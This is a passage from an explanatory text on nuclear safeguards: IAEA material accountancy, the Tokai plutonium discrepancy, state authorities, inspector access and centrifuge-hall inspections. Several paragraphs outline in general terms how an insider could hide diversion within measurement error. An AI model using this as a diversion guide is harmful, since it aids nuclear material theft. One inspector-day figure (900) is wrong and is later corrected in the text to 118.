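These error rates date from the 1970s, when the IAEA derived them from operating experience, and a modern plant may do better. The agency's separate targets for individual measurements, which it updates regularly, appear in *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). But better instruments would have to make the balance much more precise. To detect the loss of 75 kg with the same probabilities, the fuel plant would need a standard error of about 23 kg, or 0.06 per cent of throughput. A plant of Rokkasho's size would need 0.05 per cent, a twentieth of the IAEA's figure, to detect the loss of 8 kg.

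An insider who knows the size of the error can exploit it without falsifying anything. If the insider removes 75 kg from the fuel plant, the staff truthfully record a lower closing stock. The loss then appears as material unaccounted for, which will usually stay below the 197 kg limit. An insider can also overstate how much uranium went into waste, which makes the unaccounted-for amount look smaller. This is easier to hide because waste is hard to measure, and the IAEA expects a standard error of 25 per cent for a separate waste store.

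An insider can also remove material and leave the records unchanged, so that a drum holds less than the amount on its label. The operator's balance will show nothing wrong, and only someone who measures the drum again can find the loss. The IAEA therefore measures a sample of items itself, compares the results with the operator's figures, and estimates what the balance would be if the same differences held for the rest.

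### Seals, cameras and more frequent balances

After verifying a cylinder, an inspector can attach a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace. If the seal is intact at the next inventory, the company and the IAEA can rely on the earlier measurement instead of weighing the cylinder again. Some seals are simple devices with unique markings that inspectors compare with a record. Others run an optical fibre through the closure and log each opening electronically.

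Cameras record activity in stores and along transfer routes while inspectors are away, and radiation detectors at doorways can register nuclear material passing through. The 165 kg that an annual balance might miss at a large reprocessing plant would still have to leave the building. Where material is difficult to measure again, the IAEA normally uses two independent devices, so that the operator does not have to repeat the measurement if one fails.

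These devices do not make the original measurement more accurate, and nobody can seal a production line while it is running. A broken seal or a gap in a recording does not prove that material is missing, since a worker may have broken the seal by accident. The IAEA measures the material again to find out.

Taking a balance more often also helps because less material passes through the plant between balances. At a plant that processes 5,000 kg of plutonium a year, about 417 kg passes through each month. If the error stays at 1 per cent of throughput, the monthly standard error is about 4 kg, and a sudden loss of 14 kg in one month has a 95 per cent chance of being detected. That is less than two significant quantities, compared with more than 20 for an annual balance.

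This calculation is optimistic. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate each month, an honest plant would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the monthly errors were independent. Lowering the rate to 1 per cent reduces that chance to 11 per cent but raises the detectable loss to about 17 kg. Monthly balances are also much less effective at exposing a slow theft. Someone who steals 8 kg evenly over a year takes only about 0.7 kg a month, far below the monthly error. The IAEA can add up the monthly results, but a biased instrument produces the same error every month, so the error accumulates along with the theft.

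The operator also has to estimate the material inside the machines without shutting them down. To do this, it uses a method the IAEA calls near-real-time accountancy, in which it keeps detailed figures for its stock, with their uncertainties, and makes them available almost as they arise. Researchers studied the method at Tokai from 1978, but monthly balances of this kind began there only in 1991. Ehinger and Johnson identify the lack of reliable figures for the operator's measurement errors as a major problem. The operator also had to declare its whole stock at an agreed moment while liquid was still flowing through the plant, including liquid in pipes, pumps and evaporators, where no one could measure it directly.

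Continuous readings from the tanks helped inspectors check declared transfers. If an operator declares a transfer of 500 litres, the level should fall in one tank and rise in another by matching amounts. At a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, inspectors copied data from paper charts for 25 tanks, and the operator would have had to fake several charts consistently to hide a transfer.

### The 206 kg at Tokai

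The Tokai reprocessing plant opened in 1977 and took spent fuel from commercial power reactors. Its first material balance area ran from where the fuel arrived to the input accountability tank. The operator chopped up the fuel, dissolved it in acid, and measured the plutonium in the resulting liquid. This was the first measurement of the plutonium, because the power stations had only calculated how much their fuel contained.

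The operator kept finding less plutonium than the power stations had calculated. By the end of September 2002 the differences had added up to 206 kg, about 26 significant quantities and roughly 3 per cent of the plutonium. The government made the figure public in January 2003. Strictly, it was an accumulated shipper/receiver difference rather than material unaccounted for, and part of the plutonium might never have existed because the reactor calculations might have been too high.

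The IAEA's own measurements had already differed from the operator's declarations, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The agency agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples from the plant's tanks of highly radioactive liquid waste, and it gave Japan the results in 1998. The operator, the Japanese government and the IAEA then examined the accounts together. Japan's science ministry, MEXT, published their explanation in April 2003 in *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況*.

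The largest part, 106 kg, had bypassed the input tank. When staff washed the filters that cleaned the dissolved fuel, the washing liquid carried undissolved particles straight to the waste tanks. Another 29 kg had decayed between the fuel leaving the reactors and being measured at Tokai, and the operator had not allowed for such decay before 1994. A further 12 kg was stuck to pieces of the metal tubes that had held the fuel. The operator found it with a neutron detector it had developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

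These corrections left 59 kg, about 0.9 per cent of the plutonium that the plant had processed. MEXT considered this reasonable given the errors in the measurements and reactor calculations, and the IAEA confirmed the revised figures. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the ministry told the Japan Atomic Energy Commission there was no fear that anyone had taken plutonium out of the plant.

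The explanation is convincing for the 147 kg the investigators traced. The remaining 59 kg is consistent with measurement error, but it is more than seven significant quantities, so the accounts alone could not rule out a theft. MEXT therefore based its assurance partly on the seals, cameras and inspections at the plant. The ministry also acknowledged that the correction had taken too long.

The IAEA has since changed how it evaluates such differences at Tokai. It now compares the fuel manufacturer's data with the reprocessing plant's measurements, leaving out the reactor calculations that it cannot verify. Studies of Tokai's past results had found a different bias for each type of reactor.

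Some of the fuel had never reached the input tank, where it would have been measured. When the plant stopped reprocessing in 2007, fuel powder remained around the machine that chopped up the fuel. Between June and September 2022, 45 years after the plant opened, the operator dissolved this powder and measured it in the input tank as part of decommissioning. Kato and colleagues report that this measurement reduced the accumulated difference.

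## What the state authority does between the company and the IAEA

The state authority checks an operator's figures for mistakes and asks the company about any inconsistencies before sending the figures to the IAEA as the state's own declaration. A careless authority can pass on a typing error that looks like missing uranium, or overlook a real shortfall.

Under the IAEA's guidance for states, the authority is responsible for regulating everyone who holds nuclear material, giving the IAEA correct and complete information on time, and making sure inspectors can get into the places they need to visit.

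### From the plant to Vienna

Suppose the plant that received the cylinder on 3 March is in the United States, and the IAEA has selected it for safeguards. The paperwork starts before the cylinder arrives. The IAEA's INFCIRC/153 template measures large transfers in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to more highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

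1,500 × 0.05² = 3.75 effective kilograms

If a company imports more than one effective kilogram of uranium that was under IAEA safeguards in the country it came from, it must notify the NRC in writing at least 12 days before unpacking the cylinder. The IAEA can then send an inspector to check the contents during unpacking, but the company does not have to wait for one.

Once the cylinder is in the store, the company has ten days to report the receipt under Part 75 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It must report a shipment by close of business on the next working day. Both reports go into the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS), the government's database, which also produces the American reports to the IAEA. The table compares the company's deadlines with those INFCIRC/153 sets for a state, assuming no date falls on a weekend or holiday.

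| Event | Company's deadline | State's deadline | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder received on 3 March | 13 March | 30 April | 48 |
| Cylinder received on 31 March | 10 April | 30 April | 20 |
| Cylinder shipped on 31 March | 1 April | 30 April | 29 |
| Export that the company will start packing on 30 June | 10 June | 16 June | 6 |
| Stocktaking from 1 to 5 June | 1 July | 5 July | 4 |

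For ordinary receipts and shipments, the authority has about three to seven weeks to find and correct mistakes. It has far less time for the results of a stocktaking, because the company's 30 days run from the start of the count and the state's 30 days run from the end. If both use all their time, the authority has only as long as the count took. Yet the stocktaking report gives the figure for material unaccounted for and is the hardest to check. An authority that wants to examine it properly has to ask for it early or follow the stocktaking as it happens.

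Many governments now send their reports through a secure website, the State Declarations Portal. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 127 states had joined it by the end of June 2025. The IAEA sends back acknowledgements, questions and summaries of the accounts through the same portal. After verifying a stocktaking, the IAEA also tells the state its conclusions about each material balance area.

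### Finding mistakes before the IAEA does

NMMSS handles more than half a million records a year, or about 2,000 every working day, so software makes the first checks. *Management of Accountable Nuclear Material*, by Rubenstone, Tabatabai and Hembree, describes how the software looks for wrong codes and badly formatted entries. Analysts then review each submission by hand before accepting it into the database, and contact the site if something does not fit. They also periodically reconcile a site's book inventory with its physical inventory.

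Many errors are simple arithmetic. INFCIRC/153 requires the company to add up the items in a batch before it rounds the total. If a batch contains 40 small samples with 10.4 grams of plutonium each, the correct figure is 416 grams. A clerk who rounds each sample first will report 400 grams, and 16 grams will appear to be missing. An authority can also check that this year's opening stock equals last year's closing stock, and that the reported receipts and shipments add up to the change in the book inventory.

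The authority can make a more powerful check by comparing two companies' reports on the same material. When one American plant sends a cylinder to another, the sender reports the shipment by the next working day and the receiver reports within ten days of its arrival. The authority can then judge whether measurement error explains any difference between their figures. If the receiver never reports, the authority knows which cylinder to ask about. The two companies would have to agree on their figures to hide a theft in transit.

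This check does not work for imports. An American company that receives uranium from abroad fills in both the supplier's half of the form and its own, so the NRC gets both halves from the same company. The IAEA is better placed to make the comparison because it receives reports from both the exporting and importing states. The United States also exchanges information with its trading partners under 24 nuclear cooperation agreements, which limit what the recipient may do with the material.

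None of these comparisons can show that the original measurement was right. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, distinguish between a correct report, which matches the company's recorded data, and an accurate one, which also matches the material within the expected measurement error. If the scale reads 0.3 per cent high, the company's report can be correct and still overstate the amount of material in every cylinder, and only an inspection of the plant can reveal the error.

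State authorities differ in how thoroughly they check operators. In the mid-1970s the IAEA described two levels of assurance. At the first, the authority checks that operators can account for their material, and perhaps tests their performance occasionally. At the second, it continuously verifies that the accounts and controls have worked, much as the IAEA does. Most state systems at that time provided only the first level. Some authorities now measure less than they once did and audit procedures instead, because their own measurements no longer turned up differences from the operator's figures.

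Cooley and Moran argue that a state authority's inspection is most valuable before the figures go to the IAEA, when it can still prevent a false report. Inspecting alongside the IAEA adds little assurance, but it disrupts the plant only once and allows a government official to accompany the IAEA's inspectors.

When an analyst cannot resolve a discrepancy, the NRC can demand a written explanation, normally within 20 days. For a cylinder that arrived at the end of March, the explanation may come after the state's report to the IAEA is due. The government then sends the figure it has and corrects it later, as INFCIRC/153 allows. The IAEA can still see what the state first reported.

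### Four ways to organise the work

In the United States, the NRC regulates the companies, but the NMMSS database belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The NRC contributes money and technical support for the commercial accounts. The system descends from the Manhattan Project's accounts and still covers both military and commercial material. Officials also use it to allocate the government's own stocks and to value them as assets.

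The arrangement gives the government a single set of accounts, but the software is old. Rubenstone and colleagues, who work on the system, report that its code has grown piecemeal over many years and that nobody has rebuilt the underlying platform for some time. Some government sites still submit electronic copies of paper forms, which analysts may have to retype. Experienced accountants are retiring, and some are the only people who know why the government recorded older material as it did.

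In Japan, the Nuclear Regulation Authority holds the legal powers but uses a designated outside body, the Nuclear Material Control Center, for much of the routine work, including processing accounting reports and carrying out inspections. This lets a small group of specialists build up experience without moving between government posts every few years. The IAEA has a regional office in Tokyo. It also jointly operates a laboratory at Rokkasho, so samples from the reprocessing plant do not have to be sent to Austria.

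In the European Union, the authority is a regional body, the European Commission. Companies send it their accounts, its inspectors visit plants in every member state that has them, and it reports to the IAEA. A French company's figures therefore go through an institution outside the French government. The Commission can also afford expertise that a country with one or two reactors could not. It has developed software with the IAEA for reviewing data from monitoring equipment, and the IAEA approved the software for more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025. The two are also working on a system that would analyse monitoring data from Finland's underground spent fuel store in near real time.

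Britain had to replace this regional authority with a national one. The government announced in January 2017 that Britain would leave Euratom, and ONR took over at the end of December 2020, almost four years later. In that time ONR recruited and trained inspectors and acquired a new database, the Safeguards Information Management and Reporting System, to receive operators' accounts and prepare reports to the IAEA. If Britain had left in March 2019, as originally planned, ONR would have had little more than two years to prepare.

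Britain also started with many advantages. ONR already regulated the safety and security of the same sites, the operators had kept Euratom accounts for decades, and the new rules could be based heavily on the old ones. A government creating an authority for an industry that had not kept such accounts would probably need longer.

### What a good authority earns

INFCIRC/153 limits how much routine inspection the IAEA may carry out at a plant. For a large factory that handles uranium enriched to no more than 5 per cent, the yearly maximum is 100 inspector-days plus 0.4 days for each effective kilogram of annual throughput or stock, whichever is greater. The fuel plant with a yearly throughput of 40,000 kg of uranium-235 handles about 800,000 kg of uranium, or 2,000 effective kilograms:

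100 + 0.4 × 2,000 = 900 inspector-days

The IAEA does not have to use them all. When it sets the actual number, one factor it should consider is the effectiveness of the state's accounting and control system (paragraph 81(b)). The IAEA looks at how promptly reports arrive, whether they agree with its own measurements, how much material is unaccounted for, and how well that amount is measured. It also considers how far operators are "functionally independent" of the state's accounting system, that is, how separate the people who run a plant are from the people who check its books.

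A good authority can therefore reduce the number of days that inspectors spend in a company's plant. In the 1970s the IAEA's Board went further and accepted that the IAEA could aim to detect only larger losses where a state continuously verified its operators' accounts. If the state's checks fell short, the IAEA could increase its own again. But the IAEA admitted that nobody had quantified how much a stricter state system improved the IAEA's conclusions. How much the IAEA reduced its checks depended mainly on negotiation.

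Today the clearest savings come from sharing work and equipment. Cooley and Moran report that the IAEA has saved resources in Europe by conducting joint inspections and training with Euratom and sharing equipment. The IAEA can use an authority's instrument only if it can confirm that the data are authentic and calibrate the instrument independently. When the IAEA and the authority inspect together, their procedures must also allow the IAEA to reach its own findings.

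The authority's inspection records are much harder for the IAEA to use, even though they may be more detailed than its own and could reduce duplicate work. A national authority is usually part of the government, so Cooley and Moran conclude that it "must be assumed to be complicit" if the state diverts material. By their account, the IAEA had not found a way to use these records to save effort without making safeguards less effective. The IAEA therefore still has to measure some of the uranium itself, however good the authority is.

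### Weak authorities

The IAEA acknowledges that the effectiveness of its safeguards depends "to a large extent" on state and regional systems and on how well the authorities cooperate. Some authorities cannot do what the agreement requires. Cooley and Moran write that these authorities may lack legal power, money, technical skill or an understanding of their obligations, and they treat unwillingness as a separate problem. The IAEA first offers training and advice. If a state refuses to improve, the Director General can inform the Board, and the IAEA may have to do more verification in the meantime.

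Since 2004 a government has also been able to request an advisory mission, in which IAEA staff and outside experts review its laws, its state authority and the accounts at its plants. The mission, which is not an inspection, takes three to seven working days after six to nine months of preparation, and ends with a report of recommendations to the state. By 2021 the IAEA had conducted 24 missions in 23 countries (IAEA, 2021), an average of fewer than 1.5 a year. It conducted two more in the year to June 2025, in Bolivia and Cameroon.

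These missions probably help governments that already want a better system. They are less useful for finding the worst authorities, because reviewers come only when a state invites them, and a state that has neglected its accounts or has something to hide does not have to invite them.

The IAEA offers longer support through its COMPASS programme. In January 2024 it began a new round with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. In the year to June 2025 it delivered 20 activities under the programme, including reviews of national regulations and a mock inspection. In the same period the IAEA trained more than 350 people from 147 states. The breadth of this training suggests that many countries have only a few people who know how to do the work, and that an authority can lose much of its competence when one or two leave.

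Published figures give only a rough idea of how many authorities are weak. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), citing the IAEA's report for 2025, says that 75 of the 138 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol received the "broader conclusion", the IAEA's finding that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The evaluation was still under way for the other 63.

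Not all 63 reflect a failure by the state authority. Cooley and Moran write that the IAEA has withheld the conclusion from some states because of deficiencies in important areas of cooperation. But Ukraine did not receive it for 2025 because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some of its declared material, even though the European Union praised the Ukrainian authorities' cooperation.

In June 2025, 13 states still had an old version of the small quantities protocol, which suspends most reporting duties for countries with little or no nuclear material. These states do not have to send even an initial list of what they hold, and the IAEA cannot routinely inspect them. However competent their officials may be, the IAEA has no accounts from them to verify, and it no longer draws any conclusion about them.

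### When the authority shares the industry's interests

The most serious objection to relying on state authorities is that they may not want to find anything wrong. The government may own the plants, or may have promised voters cheap electricity from them. The authority's specialists often trained in the industry and may return to it. A discrepancy can embarrass both the company and the officials who approved its accounts.

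The Tokai reprocessing plant shows how this can happen. When the accumulated difference there reached 206 kg of plutonium, Japan's science ministry was responsible for both safeguards and the public corporation that ran the plant. There is no sign that the ministry hid a theft, but an authority without responsibility for the plant's success would have had less reason to leave the difference unexplained for years. Japan moved safeguards to the new Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2013, after the Fukushima accident discredited its old system of nuclear regulation.

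To prevent such conflicts, IAEA guidance calls for an independent authority with its own legal powers, staff and money. Where the state itself runs nuclear plants, the IAEA has advised it since the 1970s to clearly separate the people who operate them from those who keep the accounts. Under the model subsidiary arrangements, a government must also tell the IAEA which of its bodies have regulatory power, carry out audits and make independent measurements.

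But the IAEA cannot reorganise a government. Under paragraph 81(b) it can respond to an authority that lacks independence with more inspections, up to the limit for the plant, a fairly mild penalty that falls mostly on the operator. The paragraph is also narrower than the objection, because it covers whether operators are independent of the accounting system but not whether the authority is independent of ministers who want the industry to grow.

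A regional authority reduces the problem. In Euratom, a government that wanted to falsify its accounts would have to deceive or recruit European Commission inspectors from other countries. Argentina and Brazil have a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants, and the two countries, as rivals, have reason to look closely. But the Euratom Treaty also gives the Commission the task of helping the nuclear industry grow, and member states that depend on the same fuel plants may share an interest in avoiding a scandal.

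The state authority's independence matters most when a company cheats its own government, because an authority close to the company may never look for violations. Independence helps much less against cheating by the government, because even an authority with its own budget and a strict conflict-of-interest policy is subject to the state's laws, and its officials can be ordered to sign false reports. To guard against false reports, the IAEA relies on its own measurements and on reports from other states.

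## Inspector access and the protection of company secrets

IAEA inspectors have to work inside a company's plant to check its figures, and while there they may see how it makes a better fuel pellet or a more efficient centrifuge. The IAEA's INFCIRC/153 template protects such secrets mainly by limiting where inspectors can go, how often they can come and what they can take away. These limits suit fuel factories fairly well, but they led to a long dispute over centrifuge plants, because companies most wanted to close off the hall that inspectors most needed to see.

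### Who may enter, where and at what notice

A government can refuse individual inspectors. The IAEA's Director General sends the government each proposed inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the government has 30 days to accept or object. If it objects, the IAEA must propose someone else. A country with a centrifuge plant can therefore turn away inspectors from a country it suspects of wanting centrifuges. A government could also block inspections altogether by refusing every inspector, so the Director General can take repeated refusals to the Board of Governors.

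On a routine inspection, inspectors can see only the plant's records and the "strategic points" agreed for it in the subsidiary arrangements, so they have no right to enter a research laboratory next door. INFCIRC/153, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), defines strategic points as places that together provide all the information safeguards normally require. They can include the plant's key measurement points and the places where the IAEA uses seals or cameras.

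The IAEA carries out ad hoc inspections before it and the state have agreed on the strategic points, or when material enters or leaves the country. Until they agree, inspectors checking the state's first report can go wherever that report shows nuclear material. A company that wants to limit inspectors to a few places therefore has a good reason to help finish its facility attachment quickly.

A special inspection can go beyond these limits. The IAEA can seek one to verify a report of a loss or when it considers the state's information inadequate. The IAEA and the state must then consult at once. Inspectors get access to additional places only if the state agrees, but the Board can demand urgent action if it does not.

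| Visit | Where inspectors may go | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | Strategic points and records | 24 hours |
| Routine, most other plants | Strategic points and records | One week |
| Ad hoc, to check the state's first report | Wherever the report indicates nuclear material | One week |
| Ad hoc, to check an import or export | The place the state has named | 24 hours |
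| Special | Additional places agreed with the state | As soon as possible after consultation |

The notice tells the state who is coming, which plants they will visit and when. A dishonest company could use a week's warning to bring back missing material or tidy up false records. Paragraph 84 therefore lets the IAEA carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. The IAEA must still tell the state, whenever practicable, the general periods in which to expect announced and unannounced visits.

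Inside the plant, inspectors can measure the material, check the calibration of instruments, watch staff take samples, and obtain duplicates of those samples. They may not operate equipment or give orders to staff, so an inspector who wants a cylinder moved has to ask the operator to move it. The state can send an escort, as long as the escort does not delay or obstruct the inspectors' work.

### The ceiling on routine inspections

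INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspections in inspector-days. One inspector-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours, so two inspectors who spend three days there use six. For a large plant that handles uranium enriched to no more than 5 per cent, the yearly maximum is

100 + 0.4 × √E

where E is the plant's annual throughput or stock in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. A plant that handles 1,000 tonnes of 4 per cent enriched uranium a year has a throughput of 1,000,000 × 0.04², or 1,600 effective kilograms. The square root of 1,600 is 40, so the maximum is

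100 + 0.4 × 40 = 116 inspector-days

The correct maximum for the fuel plant with 2,000 effective kilograms is 118 inspector-days, not the 900 given earlier. The earlier figure left out the square root, which is missing from an unofficial online copy of INFCIRC/153.

Because of the square root, the ceiling rises very little as plants grow. A plant with four times the throughput, or 6,400 effective kilograms, has a maximum of 132 inspector-days. But the number of cylinders that inspectors must test to find a given loss grows roughly in proportion to the number in the store. The ceiling therefore limits inspectors more at a large plant than at a small one, unless they have faster instruments.

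The limits are much higher for material closer to weapons use. For plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the formula is 30 × √E, with a minimum of 450 inspector-days. The Rokkasho plant is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium, so its limit would be about 2,680 inspector-days, compared with 50 for a power reactor. The earlier figure of just under 5 tonnes for Rokkasho's output counts only the fissile isotopes of plutonium.

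The IAEA must keep its inspections to the minimum it needs, but at an enrichment plant it can quickly use up its yearly allowance of inspector-days. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) estimates that the yearly inventory check may take ten inspectors five working days at some plants, or 50 inspector-days. At a plant with a ceiling of 116 inspector-days, that would leave 66 for the rest of the year, enough for two inspectors to spend less than three days there each month.

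### How the NRC controls the door

When the IAEA plans to inspect a company in the United States, it notifies the State Department, and the NRC then informs the company in writing. Under Part 75 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the company should contact the NRC immediately if the visit would unduly disrupt its work or if key staff will be away.

The company may admit a person with IAEA credentials only if the NRC has authorised that person to inspect on that date. If someone claims to represent the IAEA, the company must telephone the NRC about their credentials within an hour, and keep an unconfirmed visitor out until the NRC replies. It must also call promptly if an inspector arrives without notice. These rules protect the company from impostors, such as a competitor's engineer with a forged badge, and leave the NRC to decide which inspectors are genuine.

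An NRC employee accompanies the inspectors at all times, and the company may send its own staff too. INFCIRC/153 only gives a state the right to provide an escort, but Part 75 commits the NRC to providing one. The escort can settle many practical disputes on the spot. But a worker who wants to tell an inspector about false accounts would have to do it in front of a government official. For an unannounced inspection, the NRC also needs someone who can reach the plant quickly, or the escort rule could delay the inspection.

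The company must let inspectors examine its records, watch measurements and use IAEA equipment, and must ship samples to the address they give. Inspectors may request other measures, but these need the NRC's approval. Inspectors cannot require the company to carry out any operation that would violate its licence, including the plant's safety limits.

### Protecting processes and documents

Suppose the fuel company has a secret method of pressing pellets. It can ask the state to request a special material balance area around the press room, which the IAEA may establish under INFCIRC/153. Inspectors then check what enters and leaves the room without seeing the press. If 1,000 kg of uranium enters as powder and 998 kg leaves as pellets, scrap and waste, they know that 2 kg is still in the room or missing.

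The company still has to take inventory inside the room, which may mean emptying the press. The method works because pressing a pellet does not change its enrichment, so inspectors can learn most of what they need from measurements taken outside the room. It is much harder to apply to an enrichment process, because part of what inspectors need to know is what happens to the uranium inside.

Sensitive documents can also stay with the company or its government. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to ask for only the minimum information it needs. If the state requests it, the IAEA must examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises. Under section 75.13 of the American rules, a company can ask the NRC not to send the IAEA a document that the company normally keeps confidential. The company must identify the sensitive part and explain its reasons in full. The NRC weighs the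 company's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate with the IAEA. If the NRC grants the request, it chooses a place where inspectors can readily examine the document.

A company gets this protection only if it refers specifically to section 75.13; asking the NRC to keep a document from the public is not enough. The NRC can also withhold some information from the IAEA entirely, so that inspectors cannot read it even on site, but only where the safeguards agreements allow this.

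At enrichment plants, the IAEA usually leaves sensitive photographs and drawings on site in a locked enclosure that it and the national authority both seal. Durst and colleagues explain that inspectors use photographs of the centrifuge hall to check whether the equipment has changed. The joint seal prevents inspectors from taking the pictures away and the operator from secretly replacing them with newer ones.

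The IAEA must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets that it learns through safeguards. It may share specific information with its Board and with staff who need it for their safeguards work, but only as far as necessary. It may not pass the information to another government or a company. It may publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree.

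A company would find it hard to enforce the IAEA's duty of confidentiality because it is not a party to the safeguards agreement. INFCIRC/153 provides for damage claims between the state and the IAEA under international law, so the company would probably need its government to act for it. Even an inspector who keeps a design confidential will remember how the machine works, so companies with valuable designs prefer to cover the machine before the inspector arrives.

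### Wider access under the Additional Protocol

Inspectors who visit only the strategic points do not see most of a site. Under the Additional Protocol, they can ask to visit any place on the site of a nuclear plant to check for undeclared material and activities. If they are already there for a routine or ad hoc inspection or to check the plant's design, they can normally get in within two hours. Otherwise the IAEA gives 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also visit workshops and laboratories away from the site if the state has declared them.

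On these visits, known as complementary access, inspectors look around, examine relevant records and use radiation detectors. They may also wipe surfaces with cloth to collect particles, which a laboratory can analyse for traces of highly enriched uranium. In the United States, the government must authorise this sampling.

Wider access makes it more likely that inspectors will see something unrelated to their task, so the Additional Protocol allows managed access. The NRC's 2008 rule lists the main methods. Staff can remove papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers and limit instruments or sampling to the purpose of the visit. In exceptional cases, they can let only individual inspectors into certain areas. A company must say in its declarations to the NRC where it needs such protection, so officials can plan for it before the IAEA asks to visit.

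A workshop that makes centrifuge rotors might also work on a secret aircraft engine. If the IAEA wants to check whether the workshop has handled uranium, staff can cover the engine with a sheet while inspectors take wipe samples around it, so the inspectors learn nothing about the engine.

Under managed access, the state still has a duty to answer the IAEA's question. If it cannot allow sampling at the requested place, it must make every reasonable effort to provide another way to answer the question. If a company covers so much that the visit fails, the IAEA typically announces another visit after the two sides have clarified the arrangements, and the matter can reach the Board. Managed access works best for a narrow question, such as whether a building contains uranium, and is harder to apply when inspectors need to understand the secret equipment itself.

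### Why centrifuge halls were a special problem

A single gas centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so an enrichment plant connects many centrifuges with pipes to form a cascade. One hall may hold many cascades. A hall that produces reactor fuel one month could produce highly enriched uranium for weapons the next if its operator connected several cascades in series or fed enriched uranium back through them.

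If an operator secretly brings undeclared uranium into an enrichment hall, enriches it and removes it, the accounts of declared uranium can still balance. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981) found that access to the hall could help inspectors spot unreported feed and withdrawal equipment, altered cascades and highly enriched uranium. It noted that experts generally considered ruling out highly enriched uranium the most important task, because low-enriched uranium is not directly usable in a bomb.

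Companies and governments had two reasons to keep inspectors out. A competitor could copy the centrifuge, and so could a country that wanted nuclear weapons. Because of the second danger, even a company with no commercial rivals would have secrets to protect, and its government might insist on secrecy if the company did not.

The IAEA met this problem at an enrichment plant in Almelo, the Netherlands, which belonged to a joint project of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors asked to enter the plant and were refused. He says that from outside they could give no assurance that material was not being diverted or enriched to higher levels.

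Walker (2017) reports in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that such disagreements delayed a common approach for more than a decade. The three governments behind Almelo also disagreed with each other. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch government would agree a facility attachment for the plant without them. Their companies shared the technology, so a concession at the Dutch plant could expose British and German secrets too.

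### The Hexapartite agreement

In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (the three Almelo partners, the United States, Japan and Australia) began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom. According to *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984), the project aimed to make safeguards credible while protecting sensitive information and limiting the burden on operators.

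Gordon and colleagues prepared an American contribution to the project, using a planned plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, which the IAEA later inspected between 1983 and 1985. They considered 290 combinations of measures, objectives and ways of carrying them out, narrowed these to 84 that seemed workable, and gave ten inspection strategies as examples. Under one option, inspectors would install and maintain their own radiation detectors in the hall. Under another, company staff would replace sealed parts of the detectors while inspectors elsewhere monitored the signals.

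The most restrictive option for portable instruments kept inspectors out of the sensitive area. Company staff would carry a sealed detector around the hall, and inspectors would have to confirm from outside where it was and whether staff were using it properly. Gordon and colleagues considered this the most technically difficult approach and doubted it was feasible. Their doubt seems justified, since an operator could hide a pipe simply by pointing the detector elsewhere.

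In February 1983, the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls, combined with inspections outside them. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards at centrifuge enrichment* adds that the approach was meant to apply equally to all countries with centrifuge technology. This mattered commercially because no company wanted to open its hall while a competitor kept its own closed.

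Under this approach, the IAEA typically asks to enter the hall within two hours of notifying the national authority. Durst and colleagues put the usual number of visits at 4 to 14 a year. Inspectors compare the pipes with their reference photographs and look for unreported equipment. They can also use radiation instruments to check the enrichment of uranium in the pipes, and take wipe samples.

Inspectors do not need to see the rotors, bearings or other internal parts of the centrifuges, which normally stay inside closed casings. The central idea of the compromise is that inspectors can see from the piping how the operator has connected the machines, while the casings hide how each machine works. A designer can make this separation easier by labelling the pipes, running them in clear view, and covering displays that reveal sensitive operating conditions.

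Inspectors still face other restrictions. Operators or governments generally do not allow IAEA cameras in the cascade halls and seldom allow inspectors to draw uranium samples from the cascades. In some countries inspectors may not be able to enter at night, at weekends or on holidays, which would make unannounced visits more predictable to the operator.

The chance of detecting misuse also depends on the number of visits. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month. Suppose an operator misuses the hall for that long, and each inspection is equally likely to fall in any month of the year. The chance that at least one inspection falls in the month of misuse is 29 per cent with four inspections a year and 70 per cent with 14. Wipe samples can raise the chance of detection, because particles may remain after the operator has restored the pipes.

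Walker argues that the limited access agreed through the project, together with the non-proliferation benefits of shared ownership, was better than a deal the Netherlands might have made alone. This is plausible because a plant that three governments supervise is harder to misuse secretly, and an agreement that all the main technology holders accepted was more useful than a stricter one at a single plant.

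### Brazil's screened centrifuges

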